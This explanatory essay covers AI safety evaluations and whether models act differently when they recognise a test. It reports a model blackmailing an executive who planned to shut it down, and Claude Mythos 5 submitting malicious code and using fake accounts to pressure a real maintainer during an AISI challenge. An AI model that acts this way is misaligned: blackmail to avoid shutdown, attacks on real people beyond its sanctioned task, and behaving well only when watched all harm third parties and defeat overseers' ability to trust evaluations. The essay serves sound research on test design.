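In one scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, a model managing a fictional company's email discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was a test.

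If recognising the test caused the whole difference, the effect on a safety result could be large. A model that judged 90% of test episodes to be tests would have a measured blackmail rate of about 11%. If it judged only 10% of real situations to be tests, its blackmail rate in real situations would be about 50%.

But the runs were grouped by how the model itself described its situation, so the study shows an association, not causation. In some runs the model may have reasoned more carefully, which led it both to notice the artificial set-up and to decide against blackmail. It may also have leaned towards one action first and then described the situation to match. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to decide which runs contain signs of a test instead of leaving that to the model.

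#### An attack on a real person

In July 2026, a cybersecurity challenge run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, caused an incident outside the simulation. Agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but they also had access to the real internet. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

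Nine of the ten were among 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no harm resulted.

Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. All 43 runs used the same challenge, so this is the rate for that challenge and not for cybersecurity work in general. It isn't a deployment rate either, because the model may not have believed the targets were real, although they were. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the researchers were still unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

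#### Telling the model that the target is real

AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. This design is stronger than sorting runs by the model's own comments. Because the testers chose which runs included the statement, it can separate the effect of *telling* the model that the target is real from other differences between runs.

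Telling a model that a person is real can't by itself isolate the effect of the model believing it. A simulation can include the same statement, so the model may discount it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. The attack rate may therefore have stayed the same because the belief made no difference, or because the statement didn't change the belief.

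A further experiment makes it harder to excuse the attacks as an honest mistake. The researchers asked the model directly about situations like those in the replays. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. So it could recognize that the harm was real, but it may not have done so during the attacks, when no question prompted it to think about this. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

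The replays don't contradict the 2025 study, because they used a different model and a different task. In a cybersecurity challenge, the model is supposed to attack computers, so it may treat everything it finds there as a permitted target. An email assistant's task gives it no similar reason to treat blackmail as permitted.

#### Why did newer models attack less?

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the attacks declined because of better training or because the models had become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic found that the biased reasoning behind the incident had become less common in successive models, and suggests that changes in training are responsible.

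Comparing old and new models in the same replays can't show whether the newer ones attack less because of better training or because they recognise the test, since both changed together. Researchers could make several versions of each scenario, with more or fewer signs of a test, and run both generations on all of them. If the newer models attacked less even when they rarely recognised the test, better training would be the likelier explanation. If the difference between generations shrank as the signs were removed, recognition would probably account for much of it.

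This requires scenarios that a model can't tell from real use, which AISI has had mixed success in creating. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly et al. (2026) produced records of simulated work that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. But in an AISI evaluation that included Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, every model could reliably tell the scenarios from deployment data when prompted to. Evaluators therefore have to recheck a scenario's realism for each new model. This check measures whether a model *can* recognise a test, not whether it does so unprompted or acts differently as a result.

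Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in that evaluation. AISI calls this encouraging but can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. Bad behaviour is easier to interpret, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of a failure even when the model says it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said this on poor grounds and its targets in July were real.

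Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release did not reveal a problem this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty cybersecurity challenge that can't be solved within the permitted limits. If developers use the results to change a model, they are selecting for good scores on that challenge, and they will need to confirm a good score in a situation they haven't used.
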